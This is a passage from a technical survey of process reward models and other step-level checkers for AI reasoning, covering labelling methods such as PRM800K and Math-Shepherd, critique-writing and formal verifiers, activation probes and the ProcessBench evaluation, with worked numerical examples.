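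For most of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step because Lightman and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with outcome labels. On a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is right. On a wrong solution, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. Stopping there also limits the work, since a person without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong. Later steps are also harder to label, because a step derived from a false line can follow correctly from it and still be false. Uesato and colleagues had marked every later step as incorrect, and *AutoPRM* (2024) did the same, whereas PRM800K leaves those steps unlabelled.

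The project collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control questions and steps that labellers could not complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems remained. By comparison, Uesato and colleagues had labelled 1,560 solutions. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, which suggests that even the human labels contain a fair number of errors.

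In an early phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, labellers judged several alternative versions of each step and could write their own if all were bad. This produced long runs of neutral steps that made no progress. In the main phase, they labelled complete solutions. The team selected solutions that had wrong final answers but were rated highly by its current checker, since the checker must have misjudged at least one step in each. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. In experiments where the large finished checker supplied the labels instead of people, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as this method.

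In formal problems, a program can label each step as valid or invalid. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), each step states its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion, so the program can use symbolic rules to check whether the conclusion follows. Ordinary written reasoning rarely has this structure.

### Labels from sampled continuations

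Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human reader with a language model that finishes the solution. To label a step, this model, the completer, starts from the prefix ending in that step and writes $N$ continuations. A program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the reference answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does:

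$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*), \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \max_j\, \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*).$$

These are called Monte Carlo labels, after the practice of estimating a probability by random sampling. Peiyi Wang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained their checker on the hard labels because these required no changes to a standard language-model pipeline.

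The first two lines of the sprint trace end with the false claim that James runs 180 metres a week. If three of eight continuations from there still reach the correct answer, 540, the soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is "correct".

The soft label is a reasonable estimate of the prefix's value, though a noisy one, with a standard error of about 0.17. The hard label is harder to interpret. If each continuation succeeds with probability $V$, the chance of a "correct" label is

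$$1 - (1 - V)^N,$$

which for $V = 0.375$ is 85% with four continuations and 98% with eight. More sampling makes the wrong label more certain. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. A valid prefix from which the completer succeeds only 10% of the time has a 43% chance of getting eight failures and the label "incorrect".

Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared them with the automatic labels. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell when they sampled more continuations, which they suspected was because invalid steps were passing as correct. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones with more sampling, but checkers trained on hard or soft labels performed about equally well. An older rule, which accepts a step if its number matches one in a reference solution, much as GRACE's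 alignment does, was right 75.0% of the time on the same steps.

Monte Carlo labels are cheaper than PRM800K's, and anyone can make them for the generator they want to check. On MATH, a checker trained on Monte Carlo labels did better than one trained on PRM800K for generators built on open models. Peiyi Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to the mismatch between those generators and the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations or show that the Monte Carlo labels are more accurate.

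Sampling eight continuations for every step of every trace produces a lot of text. OmegaPRM (Luo and colleagues at Google, 2024) reduces the amount by using binary search to find the first error in a wrong trace. It samples continuations from the middle of the trace. If any reaches the right answer, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. Otherwise it searches the first half. A trace of eight steps then takes about three tests. The method keeps the prefixes and their success rates in a tree, which it uses to decide where to sample next. Its labels still estimate value. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree-search methods of this kind as the most effective way to produce step labels at scale, but Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a more modest advantage in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They retrained OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd on the same 7-billion-parameter model and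 tested them on ProcessBench, where a checker has to find the first wrong step. OmegaPRM averaged 30.8 and Math-Shepherd 27.8.

Alibaba's Qwen team found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that checkers trained on Monte Carlo labels generalised less well than those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge. This is because reaching the right answer later is a poor test of whether the current step is correct. Their remedy, consensus filtering, keeps a trace only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels place the error at the same step.

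In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the filtered checker is far better at finding errors than an unfiltered one, with a ProcessBench average of 73.5 against 30.4. The gap can't be attributed to filtering alone, because the filtered checker had 1.5 million training samples and the unfiltered one had 128,000. Discarding disagreements probably also removes many difficult cases, such as a valid step that the judge accepts but from which the completer can't finish the solution.

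### Traces that correct themselves

In the sprint trace above, the model corrects its own mistake. Such corrections are now common because training on final answers has taught many models to recheck their work. Rechecking improves accuracy but makes Monte Carlo labels less reliable. The better a completer is at noticing mistakes, the more often it recovers from an invalid prefix, and the closer that prefix's value comes to that of a valid one. If a completer repaired every mistake, every prefix would be labeled "correct".

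Xie and colleagues use a second language model to check each continuation that reaches the right answer. If a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step being labelled, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the sprint example, suppose that two of the three successful continuations begin by stating that 180 metres is the distance for one outing. The soft label falls from 0.375 to 0.125. The hard label stays at "correct" because the third continuation multiplies by 3 without mentioning the false "a week", and the second model can detect only corrections that are stated.

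They tested the labels against human ones from PRM800K, using seven models from the Qwen2.5 family as completers. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the correction improved F1 by between 3.3 and 16.4 points. The general-purpose models gained most, and for the 7-billion-parameter one, F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.685 and accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. Using a larger completer did not solve the problem, since the 32-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of only 0.549 before correction. Even after correction with this judge, about three labels in ten disagreed with the human ones. Agreement was much higher for Math-Shepherd, at 86%, although those 160 steps came from easier problems.

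The correction can't fix the labels of valid steps that look bad because the completer failed later. To fix these, Xie and colleagues train a checker on the corrected labels and compare its scores with those labels. Where a score and a label differ by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score and start training again. This assumes that a large disagreement usually means the label is wrong. The procedure worked in their tests, but it leaves in place any labeling error that the checker has learned thoroughly, because the score then matches the label.

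Repairs also raise a question about the definition of a correct prefix. If one mistake spoils everything after it, the third line of the sprint trace counts as part of a failed solution, even though it puts the reasoning right. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead ask whether the prefix contains an unresolved error. Their checker predicts two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that it breaks a sound prefix, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs a broken one. The probability $g_t$ that the prefix is sound after step $t$ is

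$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

If the false line about 180 metres has $\alpha = 0.9$, soundness drops from 1 to 0.1. If the next line has $\beta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, soundness recovers to about 0.82. The checker can't learn much about repairs from PRM800K, because the dataset's labels usually end at the first error. Gan and colleagues therefore mix a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of traces labelled only by outcome. Since the final $g_T$ depends on every earlier step, a correct ending can raise the predicted probability of a repair at an earlier step.

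### Training without step labels

Several methods drop step labels altogether. The first group needs only a program that checks the final answer.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues introduced implicit process rewards in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2025). They train a language model $p_\theta$ so that its log-probability ratio to a fixed reference model, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is high for traces with correct answers and low for the others. Because the probability of a trace is a product over its steps, the ratio splits into a sum:

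$$\lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(s_1,\dots,s_T \mid q)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_1,\dots,s_T \mid q)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(s_t \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. Each term on the right serves as the reward for one step. The split itself is exact, but reading each term as that step's contribution is an assumption. Jia and colleagues object that a sum spreads credit evenly. In a wrong trace, training pushes down the terms for the valid steps along with the term for the mistake, and the valid steps recover only if they also occur in correct traces. In their retrained comparison, the method averaged 32.5 on ProcessBench, a little above Math-Shepherd and without any sampled continuations. When Gadetsky and colleagues used such checkers to choose among eight solutions, the two methods were within half a point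 of each other.

The method of Jia and colleagues takes the same outcome labels and adds a rule: a trace is wrong if and only if at least one of its prefixes contains an error. The checker gives every prefix an error probability $p_t$. The obvious way to apply the rule is to take the highest $p_t$ as the prediction for the whole trace and train that against the outcome. This failed in their first experiments. The complete trace is itself the last prefix and is enough to predict the outcome, so the checker learned to judge only the end and gave meaningless scores before it. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favours high error probabilities:

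$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\tau}}.$$

As the temperature $\tau$ increases, this moves from close to the maximum to close to a plain average. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, which have a maximum of 0.8 and an average of 0.53, the result is 0.75 at $\tau = 0.2$ and 0.62 at $\tau = 1$.

Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough $\tau$, the best checker under this loss labels every prefix correctly. The proof assumes that the outcome labels follow the rule and that valid prefixes from failed traces also appear often enough in successful ones. Their main experiments used $\tau = 1$. At that setting, no prefix can weigh more than about 2.7 times as much as another, so the method behaves more like averaging than its name suggests. They chose this value using a part of ProcessBench with human step labels, so the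 tuning involved some step supervision.

The checker averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 38.1 for the best rival that Jia and colleagues retrained on the same 7-billion-parameter model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the lead was larger, 37.6 to 30.9. The checker still scores below those trained on human step labels, and Jia and colleagues point out that traces with a right answer but flawed reasoning violate the rule it relies on.

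Gadetsky and colleagues do without the answer key as well. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a trace and read off the probability that an existing language model gives to each sign. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

Suppose that in a two-step trace the model assigns probability 0.9 to a plus after step one and 0.7 to a minus after step two. The probability of an error at step two is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, compared with 0.10 for an error at step one and 0.27 for no error. The model judges many traces in one long input, where the proposed marks on earlier traces serve as examples for later ones. The checker learns to propose error positions that score highly. At first, this joint score could become very high if every trace got the same label, regardless of the errors, so the method needed a correction.

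This method assumes that the language model's probabilities already contain a usable judgement of each step. In the 2022 work on self-consistency, a model's probabilities for its own solutions barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. The probability used here is for a verdict on the step, not for the step's wording. On all four parts of ProcessBench, the trained checker scored higher than the same model judging traces one at a time, by 8.5 points on GSM8K and about 13 on each of the two hardest parts. It is still worse than the best supervised checkers at locating errors. If the original model consistently accepts some kind of mistake, nothing in the training signal corrects this.

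### Scoring progress

The methods so far either aim to label validity or use value as a substitute. Setlur and colleagues argued in *Rewarding Progress* (2025) that a checker meant to guide a search should learn the advantage, which is the change in value that a step brings. Their process advantage verifiers predict this change. Value alone favours steps that start from a strong prefix, even if they add nothing, such as the first line of the sprint trace.

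Setlur and colleagues measure the advantage under a second model, the prover, instead of the generator. The prover continues from the prefix before and after the step. The choice of prover matters because one that always succeeds, or always fails, gives every step an advantage of zero. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, describe the version in which the prover is the current generator with four attempts per problem. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $V$, at least one of four succeeds with probability $1-(1-V)^4$. A step that raises $V$ from 0.02 to 0.05 then has an advantage of about 0.11 instead of 0.03, while a step that raises $V$ from 0.8 to 0.9 has an advantage of less than 0.002 instead of 0.1. Using four attempts therefore shifts the reward towards progress on problems that the generator usually fails.

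Advantage labels are noisier than value labels because each is the difference between two estimates. With eight single continuations before the false line in the sprint trace and eight after it, the standard error of the difference is about 0.24, about three times the advantage of 0.075. A checker has to average out this noise over many similar steps.

Zhou and colleagues compare each prefix with no prefix at all. If $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prefix, the gain of a prefix $p$ for a solver $m$ on question $q$ is

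$$g_m(q,p) = V_m(q,p) - V_m(q,\varnothing).$$

For a single solver, the gain of a prefix is the sum of its steps' advantages, because the intermediate values cancel. The three lines of the sprint trace have a gain of 0 + 0.075 + 0.6 = 0.675. To get labels, Zhou and colleagues had a group of small models attempt each problem with and without the prefix, rescaled the gains for each model and averaged them. They then trained a checker on 280,000 pairs of prefixes to prefer the prefix with the larger gain.

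Both prefixes in a training pair come from the same problem and have the same baseline, so for any one solver, the prefix with the larger gain also has the larger value. The paper nevertheless presents subtracting the baseline as the main difference from value, since it removes the effect of the problem's difficulty. The checker did better than a value-trained one in every beam-search test the paper reports, more likely because the training method averages over several solvers and removes pairs on which the solvers disagree.

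Zhou and colleagues examined how much a prefix's usefulness depends on the prefix itself and how much on the solver before settling on the average. When gains were averaged by position in the trace, those of different small models rose and fell together. For individual prefixes, agreement was only moderate, though it was higher between models of similar ability. A hint that reveals the method can help a weak solver a great deal but give no benefit to one that would have found the method anyway.

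## Checkers that write critiques, use formal proof or read activations

The checkers in the previous sections read the text of a step and return a score. The score doesn't explain why a checker rejected a step such as "3 × 60 = 180 metres a week", so a person has to find the mistake alone. It also depends only on the text, so two generators that write the same line get the same score, even if one of them was guessing. Some newer checkers give reasons, either by writing a critique or by testing the step in formal logic. Others read the generator's activations, which can differ even when the text is the same.

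### Written critiques

Lunjun Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, treated judging a solution as ordinary text generation. Their checker, GenRM, reads a problem and a solution and answers whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to "Yes" is the score. In one version, GenRM writes out its reasoning first, so it can redo a calculation line by line.

ThinkPRM and GenPRM apply this idea to single steps. Given a problem and a solution, each writes a critique with a label for every step. StepWiser (2025) is another checker of this kind. Khalifa, who led the work on GRACE, also led ThinkPRM. Training these checkers to write critiques still requires labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ThinkPRM and GenPRM both learned from critiques by reasoning models with about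 32 billion parameters. The critiques used to train ThinkPRM were filtered with human step labels, and those used to train GenPRM were filtered with Monte Carlo estimates.

Outside maths, critiques have helped less. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a checker for answers to everyday search queries. For each sentence, it first decides whether the sentence matches the supporting documents, then reasons about whether it is true. The two judgements can differ. If a document says the novel *1984* was published in 1949, for example, a checker may accept the claim that Orwell wrote it that year, when he wrote it in 1948. A checker that gave only labels scored an F1 of 0.319 on incorrect sentences, and the one that reasoned scored 0.338. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct labels then made the checker worse. Most sentences in the data were true,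 and the checker improved only when Ma and colleagues added a reward for catching false ones.

### TIPS: rewarding only the verdict on the answer

Fan and colleagues used no step labels in training. They had noticed that a language model often checks the steps even when its task is to judge the final answer. In their example, a solution uses the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1 to conclude that 0 raised to an enormous power is 1. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, wrote that the rule was correct but that the solution had applied it backwards, and therefore judged the answer wrong.

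TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision) gives the model a problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs. The model writes a critique, then a label of 0 or 1 for each paragraph, then a label for the final answer. The reward $r$ is 1 if the label for the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the paragraph labels.

For each solution, the model writes $G$ critiques, and the training program compares each reward with the group's average:

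$$\hat A^{(i)} = r^{(i)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r^{(j)}.$$

If six critiques out of eight reach the right verdict, those six score +0.25 and the other two score −0.75. Training then makes every token, including the step labels, more probable in the six and less probable in the other two. This algorithm, called GRPO, has no effect when the verdicts in a group are all right or all wrong.

Fan and colleagues trained their checkers on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, with one pass through the data. On ProcessBench, the F1 score for locating the first error rose from 63.8 to 77.7 for the standard version of Qwen3-4B and from 60.3 to 85.2 for the version that reasons at length before answering.

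The gain came from practice at judging, not from getting better at solving maths problems, which would also have helped the model to spot wrong answers. Fan and colleagues tested its problem solving on two competitions from 2026. The standard version scored the same as before on one, 53.3%, and dropped from 36.4% to 31.8% on the other. When they instead trained the same model to solve problems, its ProcessBench score fell by one point.

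The improvement also depended on the critique. When Fan and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that asked only for labels, the step score improved by 0.7 points instead of 13.9, and verdicts on the final answer became less accurate. But responses averaged about 1,829 tokens with a critique and 48 without, and a user could use the extra tokens to sample more solutions instead.

Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked the critiques that the trained standard version wrote for 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model correctly located the first error in 47 of them, but correctly explained it in only 38 of those 47.

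### The bound on information about the steps

Fan and colleagues support the method with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ stand for the true labels of the steps, $D$ for whether the final answer is truly correct, and $Z$ for the critique. Let $R$ be the model's internal state when it has read the solution but not yet written anything. Entropy, $H$, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit, and a certain event has none. The quantity $I(Z;Y\mid R)$ is the amount by which the critique reduces uncertainty about the step labels for someone who already knows $R$. If $P_e$ is the probability of a wrong verdict on the answer and $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability, then

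$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

Suppose the model can't predict from reading alone whether the answer is right, but usually can after writing a critique. The critique must then contain information about the outcome that $R$ lacked. If the correctness of the steps determines whether the answer is right, information about the outcome is also information about the steps. The bound subtracts the uncertainty left by wrong verdicts and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even given every step label.

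In a made-up example, the outcome has 0.9 bits of uncertainty before the critique and 0.1 bits once the step labels are known. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong, the critique carries at least 0.9 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.51 bits about the steps. If 20% are wrong, this lower bound falls to 0.08 bits.

The guarantee can't exceed one bit, because $D$ has only two values. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution can take about 3.5 bits, because there are eleven possibilities, counting "no error". A critique could satisfy the bound by conveying only that there is a mistake somewhere. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how TIPS finds the right step, and the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

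Fan and colleagues list four conditions that weaken the transfer from outcomes to steps:

- The model can predict the outcome without a critique, for instance because the answer looks wrong at a glance. $H(D\mid R)$ is then small.
- Training fails to make the verdicts accurate, so $H_b(P_e)$ stays large.
- The steps don't settle the outcome, so $H(D\mid Y,R)$ is large. This is common in tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, because it can fail by leaving out an action without taking any clearly wrong step. On a benchmark of such tasks, TIPS raised the accuracy of locating the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average.
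- The model is too weak to check steps in writing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct soon became better at judging answers, but its step score peaked early and then fell. A version that had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 didn't have this problem.

TIPS also has difficulty with solutions that reach the right answer through an invalid step, because its reward never favours finding the error. In the sprint trace that ends in 540, a critique that points out the false "a week" and judges the answer wrong gets no reward. A critique that accepts the answer gets the full reward, whether or not it points out the error.

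### Translating steps into logic

A written critique is itself a chain of thought, so it can also contain probable but wrong steps. A formal check leaves the final judgement to a program that follows fixed rules. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) built such a checker, VeriCoT, for ordinary prose. It receives the question, any source documents and the trace. If it accepts the trace, it returns a logical formula for each step and the premises the steps rely on. If not, it returns the reason for each failure.

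In one of their examples, a child qualifies for a benefit if he is under 21 and lives with a parent. The trace states that Charlie was born in 2005 and is therefore at most 18 in 2023. A language model translates the second claim into

$$\mathrm{age}(\text{Charlie}, 2023) \le 18.$$

The next part of the work goes to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. If the new formula can't be true alongside what the system has already established, the step is a contradiction. If the negation of the formula can't be true alongside it, the step follows. Here neither holds, because nothing so far connects birth years with ages. VeriCoT then has the language model propose missing premises from the question, the documents or common sense. It proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth:

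$$\forall x, y:\ \mathrm{age}(x,y) \le y - \mathrm{birthYear}(x).$$

With this premise, Z3 can prove the step. VeriCoT marks a step "ungrounded" if it finds no suitable premise, and "untranslatable" if the translation fails after repeated attempts. The claim "Charlie is at most 15" is ungrounded by Feng and colleagues' own definitions, although they write that it would contradict the premise about ages. It neither follows from that premise nor contradicts it, because a person who is at most 18 may or may not be at most 15.

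A formal checker can misjudge a step if the formula doesn't mean the same thing as the original sentence. For example, the step "3 × 60 = 180 metres a week" is false, because the numbers in the question give 540. A careful translation sets James's weekly distance to 180, and the solver finds a contradiction. A careless translation drops "a week" and keeps only the equation 3 × 60 = 180, which the solver correctly proves, so the false step passes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove that the formulas follow from the premises, but can't guarantee that the original text or the premises are correct.

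The premises may also be false, because the language model looks for ones that would make the step follow. VeriCoT discards premises that contradict what it has already established, but a false premise can pass this test. In an optional second check, a language model judges each premise. On tax-law questions, it judged 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (LegalBench-SARA), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the translator. The figures are percentages.

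| Dataset | Traces that pass | Correct answers among passing traces | Correct answers among all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

A trace that passes is more likely to have a correct answer, though on BioASQ the difference is only three points. Most traces fail, including roughly five in six of the tax-law traces with correct answers. Some of these may contain a real mistake. The most common verdict was "ungrounded", which can mean that the step is unsupported or that the language model didn't find the premise the step needed. Without the search for premises, at most 3.3% of traces passed on any dataset.

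Feng and colleagues also sent the errors back to the generator, which rewrote the failed traces. The pass rate rose to 60.6% on ProofWriter, 36.9% on BioASQ and 23.0% on the tax-law questions, but accuracy fell by about two points on ProofWriter and changed by at most one point on the others. The rewriting seems to have made the reasoning easier to verify without making the answers more accurate.

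VeriCoT needs several calls to a large language model for many of the steps, since each new premise must also be translated into formal logic. An earlier method, described in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling et al., 2023), doesn't use formal logic. Each step lists the statements it relies on, and a language model checks the step against only those premises. This gives the checker less to read, but the verdict still comes from a language model.

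Other researchers translate the reasoning into Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025) used such checks as feedback for training models on maths problems. Lean's library of established mathematics supplies definitions and theorems, so the language model doesn't have to invent premises. However, relying on this library limits the method to mathematics, and the translation can still misstate a step.

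### ReProbe: a small network that reads hidden states

The probability of a trace was a poor guide to its correctness in the self-consistency experiments, but the generator's internal state contains far more information than that probability. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, called a probe, to read that state.

As the generator writes a step, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. ReProbe leaves the generator unchanged. It compresses the hidden states from all layers and passes them through a single transformer layer, the type of network layer that language models use. It then averages the result over the step's tokens and outputs the probability that the step is correct. Another version uses attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the scores of the most likely next tokens.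 The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the process reward models in the comparison have 1.5 to 8 billion.

For training, the generator wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 maths problems from PRM800K. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the steps in one variant, and the generator labelled its own in another, both with access to the reference answers. The labelling model had to judge whether each step was both correct and relevant, so the labels mix validity with usefulness.

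The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting incorrect steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. A perfect checker scores 1, and random scoring gets roughly the share of steps that are incorrect. The process reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the best overall average of those tested, and the probe is the one trained on the generator's own labels.

| Test set | Random | Process reward model | ReProbe |
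|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.173 | 0.531 | 0.558 |
| GSM8K | 0.061 | 0.702 | 0.673 |
| ProofNet (proofs) | 0.153 | 0.310 | 0.264 |
| Trip planning | 0.524 | 0.711 | 0.799 |
| Meeting planning | 0.588 | 0.757 | 0.819 |
| Calendar scheduling | 0.486 | 0.745 | 0.785 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 0.116 | 0.334 | 0.381 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 0.125 | 0.429 | 0.553 |

On average, the process reward model was slightly better in maths and the probe was better on everything else, although both were trained only on maths. The planning results are cleaner evidence of transfer than those on StrategyQA and ScienceQA, because Ni and colleagues used some questions from those two sets to choose which version of the probe to keep. Measures of uncertainty that need no training, including token probabilities, averaged at most 0.326 over the eight sets, compared with 0.604 for the probe and 0.278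 for random scores. The generator's activations therefore contain much more information about errors than its token probabilities do.

The probe's advantage was less consistent for models that reason at length. When Qwen3-32B reasoned this way, the process reward model had the higher overall average (0.613 to 0.585), largely because the probe scored 0.535 on GSM8K and the process reward model scored 0.930.

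ReProbe takes little compute to run. It checked 500 MATH solutions in 13 seconds, compared with 34 for the process reward model in the table. Some other models took more than five minutes, but part of that gap comes from the software, since the slowest model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Training the version that reads hidden states took about four hours of GPU time. Ni and colleagues give the cost of the labels as about $200 in one place and over $2,000 in another.

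The probe needs the generator's activations, so it can't check models available only through a company's servers. It also works only with the generator it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe. If a generator has learned a false rule and applies it with full confidence, its activations may look the same as when it is right.

A probe can detect uncertainty that the text doesn't show. Two generators might both write "180 × 3 = 540", one after giving three outings a week a high probability and the other after giving seven almost the same probability as three. When Ni and colleagues combined the probe's score with that of a process reward model, the combination did better than either alone on all three maths sets, so the activations added information that the reward model had not extracted from the text. But the probe's training labels came from a model that read the text, so the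 probe learned to predict which steps such a model would reject. Its scores don't show whether the written steps match the computation behind them.

### Checking the computation behind a step

A probe can detect internal states that tend to accompany errors, but it doesn't identify what went wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the cause of errors from the model's computation. They applied their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

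Each layer of the model contains a block called an MLP, whose activations are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues replaced every MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to approximate the block's output with only a few units active at a time. These units, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as multiplication. For each step, a program works backwards from the model's output to find which features and input tokens influenced it, and how strongly. The result is an attribution graph, with features and tokens as nodes and influences as links. The program keeps the parts of the graph that account for around 80% of the influence and computes statistics such as the number of active features, their strength and the density of links. A small classifier uses these statistics to predict whether the step is correct.

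Zhao and colleagues tested their classifiers on true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. The table shows how well a classifier trained on one task worked on the others. The baseline is the best competing method for each task. None of these methods is a process reward model.

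| Training data | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

CRV beat the baseline on every task when trained on that task, but it transferred poorly to other tasks and twice did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns in the graph. Even the result on GSM8K is too weak for practical use, because to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier would also have to flag about 80% of the right ones. On arithmetic, it would have to flag 37% of the right ones.

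Their baselines included simple probes on hidden states, which scored between 53% and 56%. Those probes received only one average over the whole step, while ReProbe reads every token in every layer before it averages, which may explain the apparent conflict with ReProbe's success. The two studies also used different generators and measures, so their results don't show which kind of activation checker is better.

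CRV can find a possible cause of an error, which neither the text nor a probe's score provides. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, multiplying too early. CRV flagged the step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the error to an unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to that point and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases show that a single feature can cause an error, but they were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such a repair would work.

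Zhao and colleagues consider CRV too computationally demanding for everyday checking, because it needs a trained transcoder for every layer and a new graph for every step. The graphs also describe the model with its transcoders in place, which only approximates the original model.

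## How often checkers find the wrong step

The best checking models can usually locate an error in written reasoning on maths problems. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the standard test, OpenAI's o1-mini identified the first wrong step in 74.8% of faulty solutions and accepted 91.7% of correct ones. Many smaller or older checkers miss most of the errors there. Results are also weaker on very long reasoning traces and on records of models using tools, though those tests use different scoring.

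### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems: 400 from GSM8K, 1,000 from MATH, and 1,000 each from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which contain olympiad-level problems. Twelve Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. These models split their solutions into steps differently, so another model divided the text again into more even steps.

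People with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. They had the reference solutions because they hesitated over the harder problems without them. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three readers out of at most five gave the same verdict, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three readers all agreed on only 47.8%. The discarded solutions probably include many of the hardest to judge, so scores on the rest may overstate the checkers' ability.

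A checker receives the problem and the numbered steps, without the reference solution. It must either name the first wrong step or declare the whole trace correct. Let $a_f$ be the share of faulty traces in which it names exactly the right step, and $a_s$ the share of sound traces it accepts. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_s}{a_f + a_s}.$$

A checker with 80% on faulty traces and 90% on sound ones scores about 84.7. One that never objects scores 0, although it is right about every sound trace. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came close to this: it accepted all the sound traces but located only 15.5% of the errors, for a score of 26.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite fault. It located 44.4% of the errors but accepted only 6.2% of the sound traces, and scored 10.9. (This F1 differs from the one in earlier sections, which combines precision and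 recall.)

A checker with a high score can still be wrong in most of its objections when few traces are faulty. Suppose a checker locates the error in 80% of faulty traces and accepts 90% of sound ones. If it reads 1,000 traces, of which 100 are faulty, it correctly locates 80 errors but also objects to 90 sound traces, so fewer than half of its objections are right. A better generator produces fewer faulty traces, so a larger share of the checker's objections are false alarms.

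### Scores on the same test

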